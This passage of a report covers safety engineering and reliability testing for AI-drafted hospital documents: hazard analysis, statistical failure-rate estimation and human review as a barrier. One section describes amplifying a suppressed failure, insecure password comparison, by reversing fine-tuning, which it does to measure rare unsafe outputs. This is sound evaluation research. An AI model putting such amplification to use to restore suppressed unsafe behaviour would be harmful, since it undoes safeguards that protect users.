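| Maximizing instead of minimizing, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| "At least" instead of "at most", or the reverse | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Everything in the objective doubled | 0% | 0% |
| Extra constraint that has no effect | 0% | 0% |

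The zeros in the last two rows are harmless, because doubling every cost doesn't change which plan is cheapest, and a constraint with no effect doesn't change the plan, at least in the range the tests explore. But the zero for missing constraints is dangerous. The tests caught none of the 846 omissions when no structure was declared, because a model with a missing constraint is still internally consistent. When a structure was declared, they caught all 270 omissions they were mathematically guaranteed to detect.

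Comparing answers alone would have missed 23.8 percent of the copies with errors that the tests can in principle detect, because those copies still gave the correct optimal value. The tests caught 40.4 percent of these. On a smaller sample, a language model used as a judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, caught 91.7 percent of errors, against 47.7 percent for the tests, but it wrongly rejected 20 percent of the correct models.

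The guarantee against false alarms also depends on knowing what each number means, for instance that 40 is the number of nurses available. When a language model extracted these meanings from the text, the tests flagged 155 of 562 generated optimization models that had the right optimal value. About three-quarters of those flags came from extraction mistakes.

### Why a missing hazard is hard to find

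The safety of a whole system also depends on the hazard analysis, which produces the list of what the design must account for. Nobody has a more complete list to check the analysis against.

To make a safety analysis, engineers decide which losses they want to prevent, describe the system and the people around it, and work out how the system could cause each loss. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they do this for every control action, or command, in the system. For example, an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein, has the command "deliver the drug". The engineers ask what happens if the pump doesn't deliver it, delivers it when it shouldn't, delivers it too early or too late, or stops too soon or continues too long. They call each dangerous case an unsafe control action and write a safety requirement to prevent it.

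Reviewers can check each hazard on the list, but they can't find missing hazards by comparing the list with a source, as they could with a clinical note. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis covers every harmful failure, since some become known only through incidents years later. Siddique also expects that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause harm) for the same system, so experts don't provide a single standard either.

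Even textbook examples can be incomplete. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) compared a model's links between hazards and losses with those in the STPA handbook's examples. For a nuclear power plant, the model found all the handbook's links and added some of its own, which counted as errors. But when the researchers looked more closely at the handbook's examples, they found that several links that clearly belonged were missing.

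Software can enforce a limited kind of completeness. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool that creates a slot for each combination of a control action and one of the four questions. The model has to fill every slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. But the model also writes the list of control actions, and nothing forces that list to be complete. If the list omits a nurse silencing the pump's alarm, the tool creates no slots for that action, and the finished table still looks complete.

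The choice of model still makes a large difference. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyze its own design, a strong pair of models covered 26 of 29 safety principles and a weaker pair covered 15, by a keyword count.

### How model-drafted analyses compare with experts'

The largest comparison with engineers' work comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from real hazard analyses of one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that the driver didn't ask for. Each case describes the driving situation, including the road, weather, speeds and traffic. Nine models described the hazard and rated how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs, and how easily people could avoid the harm. A fixed table in ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard, converts these three ratings into a safety level. The lowest, QM, requires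 only ordinary quality management, and levels A to D require increasingly strict safety measures.

With a few worked examples in the prompt, all nine models were very good at naming the people at risk, scoring at least 0.956 out of 1. They were poor at reproducing the engineers' account of how the accident would happen, where the best score was only 0.2. (Another model did this scoring, and its scores agreed closely with engineers' ratings on a sample.)

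The safety levels were also unreliable. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a macro-F1 score of 0.261. Macro-F1 is 1 for perfect classification and gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. A program with a few hand-written rules scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning step by step raised the share of level A to C cases that they downgraded to QM, a dangerous error, from 14.9 to 41.0 percent. The models also assigned some cases too high a level. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 meters ahead of a car that was already slowing. The engineers rated the situation easy to control and assigned level B, but the model rated it hard to control and assigned level D, which would have added cost rather than danger.

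Wu and colleagues also found that models left out important circumstances, such as bends and slippery roads. In their printed example, the model left out that the road went downhill, but the scenario doesn't mention a slope, so part of the gap may come from information that only the engineers had. More importantly, the benchmark supplied the malfunction, so it didn't test whether the models would identify it without being told. Newer models may do better at the ratings, but this test could not show whether they miss fewer hazards.

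Siddique summarizes smaller studies with mixed results. In one, 64 percent of a model's responses contained useful information. In another, only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios from four models were valid, and in a third, about half of the unsafe control actions GPT-4 generated needed correction. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*. They found that models quickly produce useful suggestions, but that studies repeatedly report that they miss rare hazards and produce duplicates and generic entries, such as "the pump fails", which apply to any pump and don't help anyone design a safer one.

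### Generated test cases and assurance cases

Safety requirements and test cases come from the hazard analysis, so they inherit its gaps. If nobody lists a silenced alarm as a hazard, no requirement covers it and no test checks for it, even if every requirement has a test.

The main attraction of generating test cases is saving time. *Software Testing*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, estimates that writing test cases by hand for about 500 requirements can take more than 20 working days. The institute's generator automatically checks whether each test case has the parts that the standards require. A test with the wrong expected result can pass that check, so test engineers still review the tests. *Software Testing* doesn't report how many software faults the generated tests find, which would be the most useful measure. The hospital could measure this by planting faults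 in its program and counting how many the tests catch.

Models can also write assurance cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its use. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) quotes an FAA roadmap's suggestion that AI could generate certification documents. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents.

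Yu and colleagues had four models review existing assurance cases. The models found some real problems, but they also reported some that did not exist and made comments too general to be useful, so the researchers concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. As with citations on the discharge sheet, ordinary code can check that a cited document exists but not whether it supports the claim. Counterarguments missing from an assurance case are also hard to notice, as missing hazards are.

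### Breadth and speed against anchoring

Supporters of AI drafts point out that people miss hazards too. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that models can make systematic hazard analysis feasible for teams with little safety training, who might otherwise not do one. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, may in future have to justify not using it.

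*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) illustrates the argument with a person who finds 80 percent of hazards and an AI that finds 70 percent. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3). That assumption may fail for a hazard that appears in no public document, which could be hard for the model to find and easy for an analyst to forget.

A second problem arises if the analyst reads the AI's list first. Siddique describes four ways this could narrow the search. The list suggests what kinds of hazard to think about. Checking its entries takes time away from looking for others. Analysts may doubt a hazard they found themselves because it isn't on the AI's list. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis.

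Siddique's model shows how much these effects could matter. Suppose an analyst working alone finds 85 percent of hazards and the AI finds 65 percent. If reading the AI's list had no effect on the analyst, together they would find about 95 percent. With Siddique's chosen values for the four effects, the analyst finds only about 9 percent of the hazards the AI missed, and together they find 68 percent, fewer than the analyst alone. By Siddique's formula, the AI would have to find about 84 percent for the two together to match the analyst alone (the paper gives 74 percent, which doesn't fit its formula).

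These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The closest experiment Siddique cites, from 2023, tested 758 consultants, not safety engineers. The consultants' performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities. This makes the concern plausible but provides little evidence of the size of the effect in hazard analysis.

### Who should make the first list

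The same model gives quite different results when people and the AI divide the work differently:

| Arrangement | Hazards found (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| One analyst works alone | 85% |
| The AI drafts and the analyst reviews | 68% |
| The analyst does the analysis and the AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| Three analysts and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst merges the lists | 88% |
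| The analyst makes a list first, and then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The ranking depends on the assumed values, and the fourth arrangement benefits from having three analysts. By Siddique's formula, removing the AI from that arrangement would lower the result by less than 0.2 points. The case for having the analysts work before the AI doesn't depend on the exact figures. The analysts still find whatever they would have found alone, and the AI can then add hazards. This order takes longer because the analysts can't start from a draft.

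At the hospital, a pharmacist, a nurse and an engineer would therefore each list hazards of the discharge program before seeing any AI output. The model would then suggest additions, and the staff would decide on each one. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose that every generated item carry links to its sources, the assumptions behind it and a record of the expert's decision. They have not yet tested this framework, but the links would at least let a reviewer trace a suggested hazard to the part of the design that causes it. Formatting, cross-references and first drafts of test cases are safer to delegate to the model, because staff can check them against an existing list.

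Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. Suppose the staff list 40 hazards, the model lists 30 without seeing theirs, and 24 are on both lists. The model found 24 of the staff's 40, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all hazards, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if the staff and the model tend to miss the same hazards, so a result of zero doesn't prove that the combined list is complete.

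None of this works if the staff have already seen the model's list, and no one can tell from the finished analysis whether they had. Siddique notes that a hazard table engineers worked through independently can look identical to an AI draft they merely accepted. The hospital should therefore keep the staff's original lists, with dates, alongside the final one.

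## How much testing supports a claim of low failure probability

The hospital's hazard list shows which failures matter, such as a doubled dose, but not how often they will happen. Engineers describe this frequency in terms of reliability, which *Software Reliability Theory* defines as the probability that software will run without failure for a stated time in a stated environment.

A conventional program always treats the same record the same way, but it can still have a failure probability because its inputs vary, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a template program wrongly prints "twice" for some transferred patients, its next failure depends on when the next such patient goes home. A language model also draws tokens at random, so the same record can pass one day and fail the next.

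Every reliability claim needs a unit over which to count failures. Engineers count failures per hour for a flight-control computer because it runs continuously. The discharge program runs only on request, so it is more natural to count failures per discharge sheet.

### Looking for faults and estimating failure rates

Testers can look for faults so that developers can fix them, or they can estimate how often the system will fail in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) calls these debug testing and acceptance testing, and compares them to driving lessons and the driving test. An instructor keeps returning to the maneuvers that the learner finds difficult, while an examiner follows a set procedure that resembles ordinary driving. Similarly, a tester looking for faults in the discharge program would choose records with odd abbreviations and contradictory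 letters, but a tester estimating its failure rate would take records as they arrive in ordinary use.

If a program fails on 40 of 200 difficult records, that doesn't mean it will fail 20 percent of the time in use. Developers also can't tell how much safer patients are from the number of failures they fix, even if they fix all 40.

Edward Adams's classic 1984 study of nine large IBM software products found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

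Debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

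Zhao considers difficult benchmarks closer to debug testing than to acceptance testing. For example, Google DeepMind chose the seed questions for its consistency benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, only from those that an earlier model had answered wrongly at least once.

### The operational profile

To estimate a failure rate, testers need to know what the system will have to deal with. The operational profile lists the kinds of request that a system will meet in use, with their frequencies. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the next request from this profile ends in failure:

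$$\text{PFD} = \sum_x P(x)\,q(x)$$

$P(x)$ is the share of requests that are of kind $x$, and $q(x)$ is the chance that the system fails on such a request. If $x$ is one exact input, $q(x)$ is either 0 or 1 for a deterministic program, but it can be anything in between for a language model.

Suppose two wards use the same version of the discharge program (all figures are invented):

| Kind of prescription | Chance of a wrong dose | Share in the surgical ward | Share in the lung ward |
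|---|---|---|---|
| The same dose every day | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 60% |
| A dose that falls week by week | 1 in 200 | 1% | 40% |
| Wrong doses per 10,000 sheets | | 1.5 | 20.6 |

The lung ward gets about 14 times as many wrong doses, although the program is the same. This is why Zhao calls reliability a property of the user as well as of the model. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. Users whose questions mostly resembled the first test would think much more highly of the model than users whose questions resembled the second.

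Users can also differ in their wording and their requirements. Doctors in one ward may write "1x/day" where others write "once daily", so the profile has to include how often each wording and each kind of prescription occurs. If the lung ward needs a week-by-week calendar on the sheet, a sheet without one is a failure there but not in surgery.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how the wrong mix of tests can mislead testers. A hypothetical image classifier recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94 percent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86 percent. With four cats for every three dogs, roughly the ratio in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7 percent. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real frequencies.

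A hospital can draw test records at random from last year's discharge records. It can also add extra records of rare but dangerous kinds, as long as it gives them less weight in the estimate of failure probability. Last year's records won't include a medicine that the hospital started using last week, though.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the hospital draws test records at random from the profile and finds no failures. If the true probability of failure is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The hospital can claim with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below $p$ if this chance is at most 5 percent, which requires

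$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}$$

| Claim | Clean tests needed | Time to collect the records, at 50 discharges a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | 299 | 6 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 months |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 20 months |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 16 years |

The 95 percent describes the testing procedure, not the chance that this particular program meets the target. A program with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 sheets would get through 2,995 tests without a failure 5 percent of the time, and a worse program would do so less often.

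A program has to be much better than the claim to be likely to pass. One that fails once in 10,000 sheets is ten times better than a target of 1 in 1,000, but it would still fail at least once in about a quarter of 3,000-test runs. The hospital can allow for this by deciding in advance to accept one failure in about 4,750 tests. If it instead runs 3,000 tests, finds a failure and only then extends the run to 4,750, it has given the program two chances to pass, and the confidence falls to about 92 percent. If developers change the prompt to fix the failure, the count should start again, because the earlier tests were of a different version.

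### Rates that testing cannot reach

Some systems have targets far stricter than the one in the last row of the table. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

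Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. A tester would wait about 1.1 million years for a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also considered a shortcut called reliability growth modeling, in which engineers record how the failure rate falls as they remove faults and extrapolate the trend. For six experimental programs, they calculated how many faults engineers would have to remove before the extrapolated failure rate reached the target. Finding the last of these faults would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

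Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no knowledge and sees a system run without failure for a time $t_0$, the chance that it will survive a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

An observer who starts with no view of a system's reliability and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it only a one in two chance of running another 1,000. The same test can support a much more confident conclusion only if the observer was nearly that confident beforehand. With conventional software, that earlier confidence can come from a simple design or from experience with previous versions. Engineers have less basis for it with a language model, because they can't interpret its parameters and its supplier may replace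 it within months, so they have to rely more on the tests.

Systems that receive inputs rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a failure within 16 days, even at the airliner's level of reliability. The discharge program is closer to this case than to flight control, since a model can draft thousands of sheets overnight. But a person or program must also judge whether each sheet is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), wrote that faster computers had made very large tests feasible, and that the main doubt could now be whether the test equipment and the oracle were trustworthy.

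According to Littlewood and Strigini, some experts conclude from these arguments that demanding failure probabilities for design faults wastes resources and invites self-deception, while others cite the impossibility of proving such low rates as a reason to certify systems without proof. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the budget. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, a team that only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard,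 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

The hospital probably doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, human surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable surgical robot could lower the risk. If staff now write a wrong dose on one sheet in 1,000 (an invented rate), about 3,000 tests without a failure would be good evidence that the program is no worse.

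### When 2,000 tests are worth 300

The number of tests in the zero-failure rule means independent tests. Suppose the hospital also has a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines, and testers check 2,000 of its replies, from 100 conversations of 20 turns each. Replies within a conversation are not independent. If the bot misreads a dose in its second reply, it will probably repeat the mistake, because it reads its own earlier replies as part of the prompt. A conversation that starts well also tends to continue well.

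The formula for correlated judges also works here. With $N$ replies in conversations of $m$ turns, and a correlation of $\rho$ between failures in the same conversation, the equivalent number of independent replies is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 replies are worth 2,000 / 6.7, or about 300 independent replies. If all 2,000 are right, the hospital can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 100 per reply, not the 1 in 670 it could claim if the replies were independent. Longer conversations barely help, since even 1,000 turns in each of the 100 conversations would be worth only about 333 independent replies.

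The formula is an approximation, and the correlation it uses is hard to estimate from few failures. It is safer to treat each conversation as one test. A hundred conversations without a failure support a claim that fewer than about 3 in 100 conversations fail. The same applies to the discharge program if its 2,000 tests are 20 drafts from each of 100 records.

Zhao lists other causes of dependence, such as replies that use the same retrieved documents or come from the same servers. No matter how many tests run in one week with one version of a drug leaflet, they can't show what will happen with the next version.

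### Oversampling the inputs that fail

Estimating a low failure rate takes even more tests than showing that the rate is below a limit. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 percent takes 10 million random tests. Their own method needs fewer tests because a model's failures are often concentrated on a few inputs.

The fraction 2/7 caused most of one small model's failures on a question about juggling balls. Another small model had to work out how much sugar someone used, given the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water. In 86 percent of its failures, the ratio had one cup of water, which the model tended to convert needlessly into 16 teaspoons. In 81 percent of a third model's failures on one question, the problem involved an area of 35, because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

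Importance sampling uses this concentration by testing the suspicious inputs more often than they occur in use, then giving each of their failures less weight. Suppose 1 percent of the hospital's records use the abbreviation "o.d.", and the program gets 1 in 100 of these wrong and makes no other errors. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 2,000 random tests would probably find no failures. If testers make half of the 2,000 records "o.d." records, they can expect 10 failures. These records are 50 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure counts as one-fiftieth of a failure, and the estimate is (10 / 50) / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

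Testers usually don't know in advance which inputs to oversample. Kim and colleagues find them with the cross-entropy method:

1. Write each question as a template with blanks for names and numbers, and fill the blanks at random.
2. Run the model and collect the questions that it gets wrong.
3. Make the values that appear in the failures somewhat more likely in the next batch.
4. Repeat this ten times.
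5. Mix the learned distribution with the original one, so that every possible question can still come up.
6. Estimate the failure rate from the weighted failures.

Each failure's weight $w$ is the question's probability in use divided by its probability in the test. If $N$ tests produce $k$ failures, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}{N}$$

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for an equally precise estimate. That result was for one question template and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote over 4 answers, the gain for the same template almost disappeared. For other combinations of template and model, the method reduced the number of runs by a factor of at most about 17, and for many the factor was between one and five.

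The precision revealed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9 percent accurate, but their failure rates were 0.025, 0.033 and 0.061 percent.

The method learns only from failures, so it depends on failures being concentrated and on some appearing in the early batches. It also requires inputs that a program can generate by filling in blanks, and answers that a program can check. School math problems meet both conditions. The hospital could vary the dose, frequency and abbreviations in a record in the same way, but doing this for a doctor's free-text notes would be much harder. All three models were small, and the researchers left out combinations of template and model with too few failures to measure.

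### Making a failure common and calculating back

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates failure rates by working with the model's probabilities instead of its inputs. The method is for failures that developers have made rarer by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. In the main example, a model must complete a line of Python that compares two secret passwords. Using a plain `==` counts as a failure because the time the comparison takes can reveal something about the secret. After fine-tuning, 2,000 attempts would be too few to tell whether the fine-tuning had helped, because they would typically contain no failures.

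The first step is to amplify the failure by reversing the effect of the fine-tuning. For each possible next token $u$, the researchers compare its probability before fine-tuning, $p_M$, with its probability afterward, $p_N$, and build a new distribution:

$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\,\big[\log p_M(u) - \log p_N(u)\big] - \log Z_\alpha$$

The last term only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the fine-tuned model and $\alpha = 0$ the original one. Raising $\alpha$ above 0 extrapolates past the original model and makes the failure increasingly common.

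The second step is to choose how far to amplify. The researchers generate batches of text at several values of $\alpha$ and measure how much the model's probabilities have changed from the original. From this they infer the range of $\alpha$ over which the logarithm of the failure rate rises linearly, before it levels off. This step doesn't require labeling any failures.

Finally, the researchers generate 1,024 answers at the chosen setting and count the failures. In the password example, 124 failed. They also use the token probabilities of these failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with $\alpha$, which lets them extend the line back to the fine-tuned model at $\alpha = -1$.

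The estimates were compared with direct measurements of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. For 37 of them, the estimate was within a factor of three of the measured rate. Of the other four, one estimate was about five times too high and another was about eight times too low. Underestimates are more dangerous, but the direct measurement in that case was based on only eight failures.

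Extrapolation magnifies small errors. Suppose 10 percent of answers fail at $\alpha = 4$, and the rate appears to fall by a factor of 6.3 with each step down. Five steps later, at the fine-tuned model, the estimated rate is about 1 in 100,000. If the factor is actually 5, the true rate there is more than three times higher.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested only one model, Qwen3-8B, on short pieces of code with fixed prompts. Their method requires the model from before and after fine-tuning, with the full token probabilities of both. A hospital using a supplier's service is unlikely to get these, but the model's developer could run the method. The result would be a failure rate for particular prompts, and the hospital would still need its operational profile to combine such rates into an overall rate for its patients.

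### A lower bound for each prompt

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict a cautious minimum for the number of responses a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They borrow from survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial and are known only to have lived at least that long. Similarly, a model that has given 500 safe responses to a prompt may give its first unsafe one on the 501st try or the millionth.

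The method has three stages:

1. Generate many responses to each of a set of training prompts, and train a second model to predict from the prompt alone how soon an unsafe response will come.
2. Take a separate set of prompts and decide, before seeing any responses, how many to generate for each one within a fixed budget. Then check how often an unsafe response arrives earlier than predicted.
3. Lower or raise the predictions until this happens for about 10 percent of prompts.

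The second model then gives a bound for a new prompt without generating any responses. The guarantee holds even if successive responses to the same prompt aren't independent. In a test with nearly 100,000 sentence beginnings and about 30 million responses, the bounds held for close to the intended 90 percent of prompts.

The guarantee requires new prompts to come from the same population as the old ones, and it holds only on average over all prompts. The hospital might want to skip the pharmacist's check for records with a high bound, but the bound could be wrong for more than 10 percent of that group. Davidov and colleagues used a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and used an automatic classifier to label responses as toxic. If the classifier misses some kinds of toxic response, the bounds are too optimistic.

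### Zhao's roadmap

The methods for rare failures each solve only part of the problem. Zhao proposes six connected research tasks for a full reliability claim about a language model. For the discharge program, they would look like this:

| Task | What the hospital would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Define the claim | Which patients, which version, and what counts as one request and one failure |
| Learn the operational profile | How often each kind of record occurs, and when to update the figures |
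| Grade failures and calibrate the oracle | How severe each failure is, and how often the judge or reviewer is wrong |
| Model variation within a request | How doctors word the same prescription, and how often |
| Model dependence | Which tests share a patient, a document or a conversation |
| Calculate and reassess | The failure rate with its uncertainty, and which changes require new tests |

Zhao illustrates the decision with an invented customer-support service. The company will accept the service only if it is 95 percent confident that fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations end in a serious failure. Tests give an estimate of 1.8 percent, but the upper end of the uncertainty range is 2.9 percent, so the company should not accept the service yet.

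Nobody has yet tested the six parts together, and Zhao doesn't extend them to agents, whose earlier actions can change the conditions for later ones. For some small groups of patients, the hospital may also have too little data for any estimate. In that case, Zhao advises reporting a cautious bound or calling the claim unsupported.

### From "no failure in 10,000 tests" to "safe in use"

Suppose a supplier tells the hospital that its discharge program is safe because it had no failures in 10,000 tests. At best, the zero-failure rule supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. The hospital has to accept several premises to conclude from the test result that the program is safe in use.

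The supplier's 10,000 test records without a failure support a claim of low failure probability at the hospital only if they resemble the hospital's own records. If the supplier tested mainly surgical patients, the result is weak evidence about the lung ward. The supplier must also have tested on new records. If its developers adjusted the prompt until these 10,000 records passed, the result shows mostly that they fitted the prompt to those records.

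The tests also have to be independent. If the 10,000 tests are 20 drafts from each of 500 records, and results from the same record have a correlation of 0.3, they provide only as much evidence as about 1,500 independent tests. The lowest failure rate they can support then rises to about 1 in 500.

The limit calculated from the 10,000 passes also requires an oracle that would have detected every failure. If a model judge catches only half the missing warnings, the limit for missing warnings doubles, to about 1 in 1,670. If the judge never detects a certain kind of error, the tests provide no evidence about how often that error occurs.

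The program in use must be the one the supplier tested. A new model, an edited prompt or a change in the hospital's patients can make the test result outdated.

Even if all this holds, a low average failure rate can hide a high rate for a few patients. Suppose one record in 10,000 is for a medicine taken once a week, and the program always writes "once daily" for it. There is still a 37 percent chance that 10,000 random tests would include no such record and so miss the error. The hospital should therefore test dangerous medicines separately. Random tests also can't show how the program responds to someone looking for inputs that make it fail.

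The last premise is that the remaining failures are acceptable. With 50 discharges a day, a rate of 1 in 3,300 would mean five or six failures a year at this hospital and about 550 across 100 similar hospitals. Whether that is safe depends on how severe the failures are and how often someone catches them before a patient takes the medicine.

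## Human review as a safety barrier

At the hospital, the last chance to catch a wrong dose is a pharmacist who reads each discharge sheet before the patient gets it. Safety engineers call such a step a barrier, because it stands between a failure and the harm that the failure could cause. A human barrier has a detection rate, as a model judge does: the share of harmful errors that the reviewer corrects or stops. If $N$ drafts contain harmful errors at a rate $p$, and the reviewer detects a share $d$ of them, then

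$$\text{harmful errors in use} = N\,p\,(1-d)$$

A safety argument that relies on "a pharmacist checks every sheet" but gives no figure for $d$ effectively sets $d$ to 1. The hospital should also measure $d$ on drafts that have passed its automated checks, because the pharmacist may tend to miss the same errors that those checks miss.

### Approval, inspection and independent rework

"Review" can mean very different amounts of work:

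| Kind of review | What the pharmacist does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Reads the sheet and signs it if nothing looks wrong | Any error that reads well |
| Inspection | Compares each line with the record, and each important item in the record with the sheet | Errors in the record itself |
| Independent rework | Works out the dose, frequency and warnings from the record without seeing the draft, then compares | Mistakes that the pharmacist and the model both make |

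A reviewer's signature on AI-generated text doesn't show whether the reviewer checked it. In some cases, the reviewer can approve the text but isn't able to check it. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* describes a physician who assumed that an AI scribe accurately recorded consultations in languages the physician didn't speak.

Many software teams have long had a programmer review each colleague's change before it goes into the program. That reviewer has help that the pharmacist checking AI-generated text lacks. Automated tests have usually run already, so the reviewer doesn't have to look for the errors they catch. The change is often small, the screen shows exactly which lines are new, and the colleague who wrote them can explain why. The pharmacist gets a whole page of new wording each time and has no author to ask about a sentence that looks odd.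 The model can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation is also generated text rather than a record of how the sentence came about.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues measured how well physicians check AI drafts in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each edited 18 drafted replies to messages that patients had supposedly sent through a hospital's website. Four of the drafts contained a serious error, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

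- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Each error was missed by 13 to 15 physicians. Only five noticed the error in the reply about the child.

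Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would therefore overestimate how often its physicians catch errors. After the exercise, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75 percent considered them safe to use.

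The study is small, so if 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 85 percent. All the physicians worked in one region. The patients were invented, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual. But the test was easier than real work in one way, because more than a fifth of the drafts had a serious error. The study also had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, some of whom might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug too.

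If the hospital takes the result at face value, it can roughly estimate how much protection pharmacist approval provides. For example, if 2 percent of 1,000 discharge sheets had a harmful error and pharmacists missed 70 percent of those errors, 14 of the 20 faulty sheets would reach patients.

Reviewers did much better in a study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. One possible reason for the difference is that speech recognizers often produce sentences that make no sense, which a reader notices, whereas the reply about the stomach bug made sense.

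### Drafted replies in everyday use

Clinicians reject many drafts before they edit anything. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It reports that few clinicians in live pilots used the drafts, and those who did almost always edited them. In the Dutch hospital study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians started from the draft for 58 percent of 919 messages. Only 43 percent of those replies kept more than a tenth of the suggested text.

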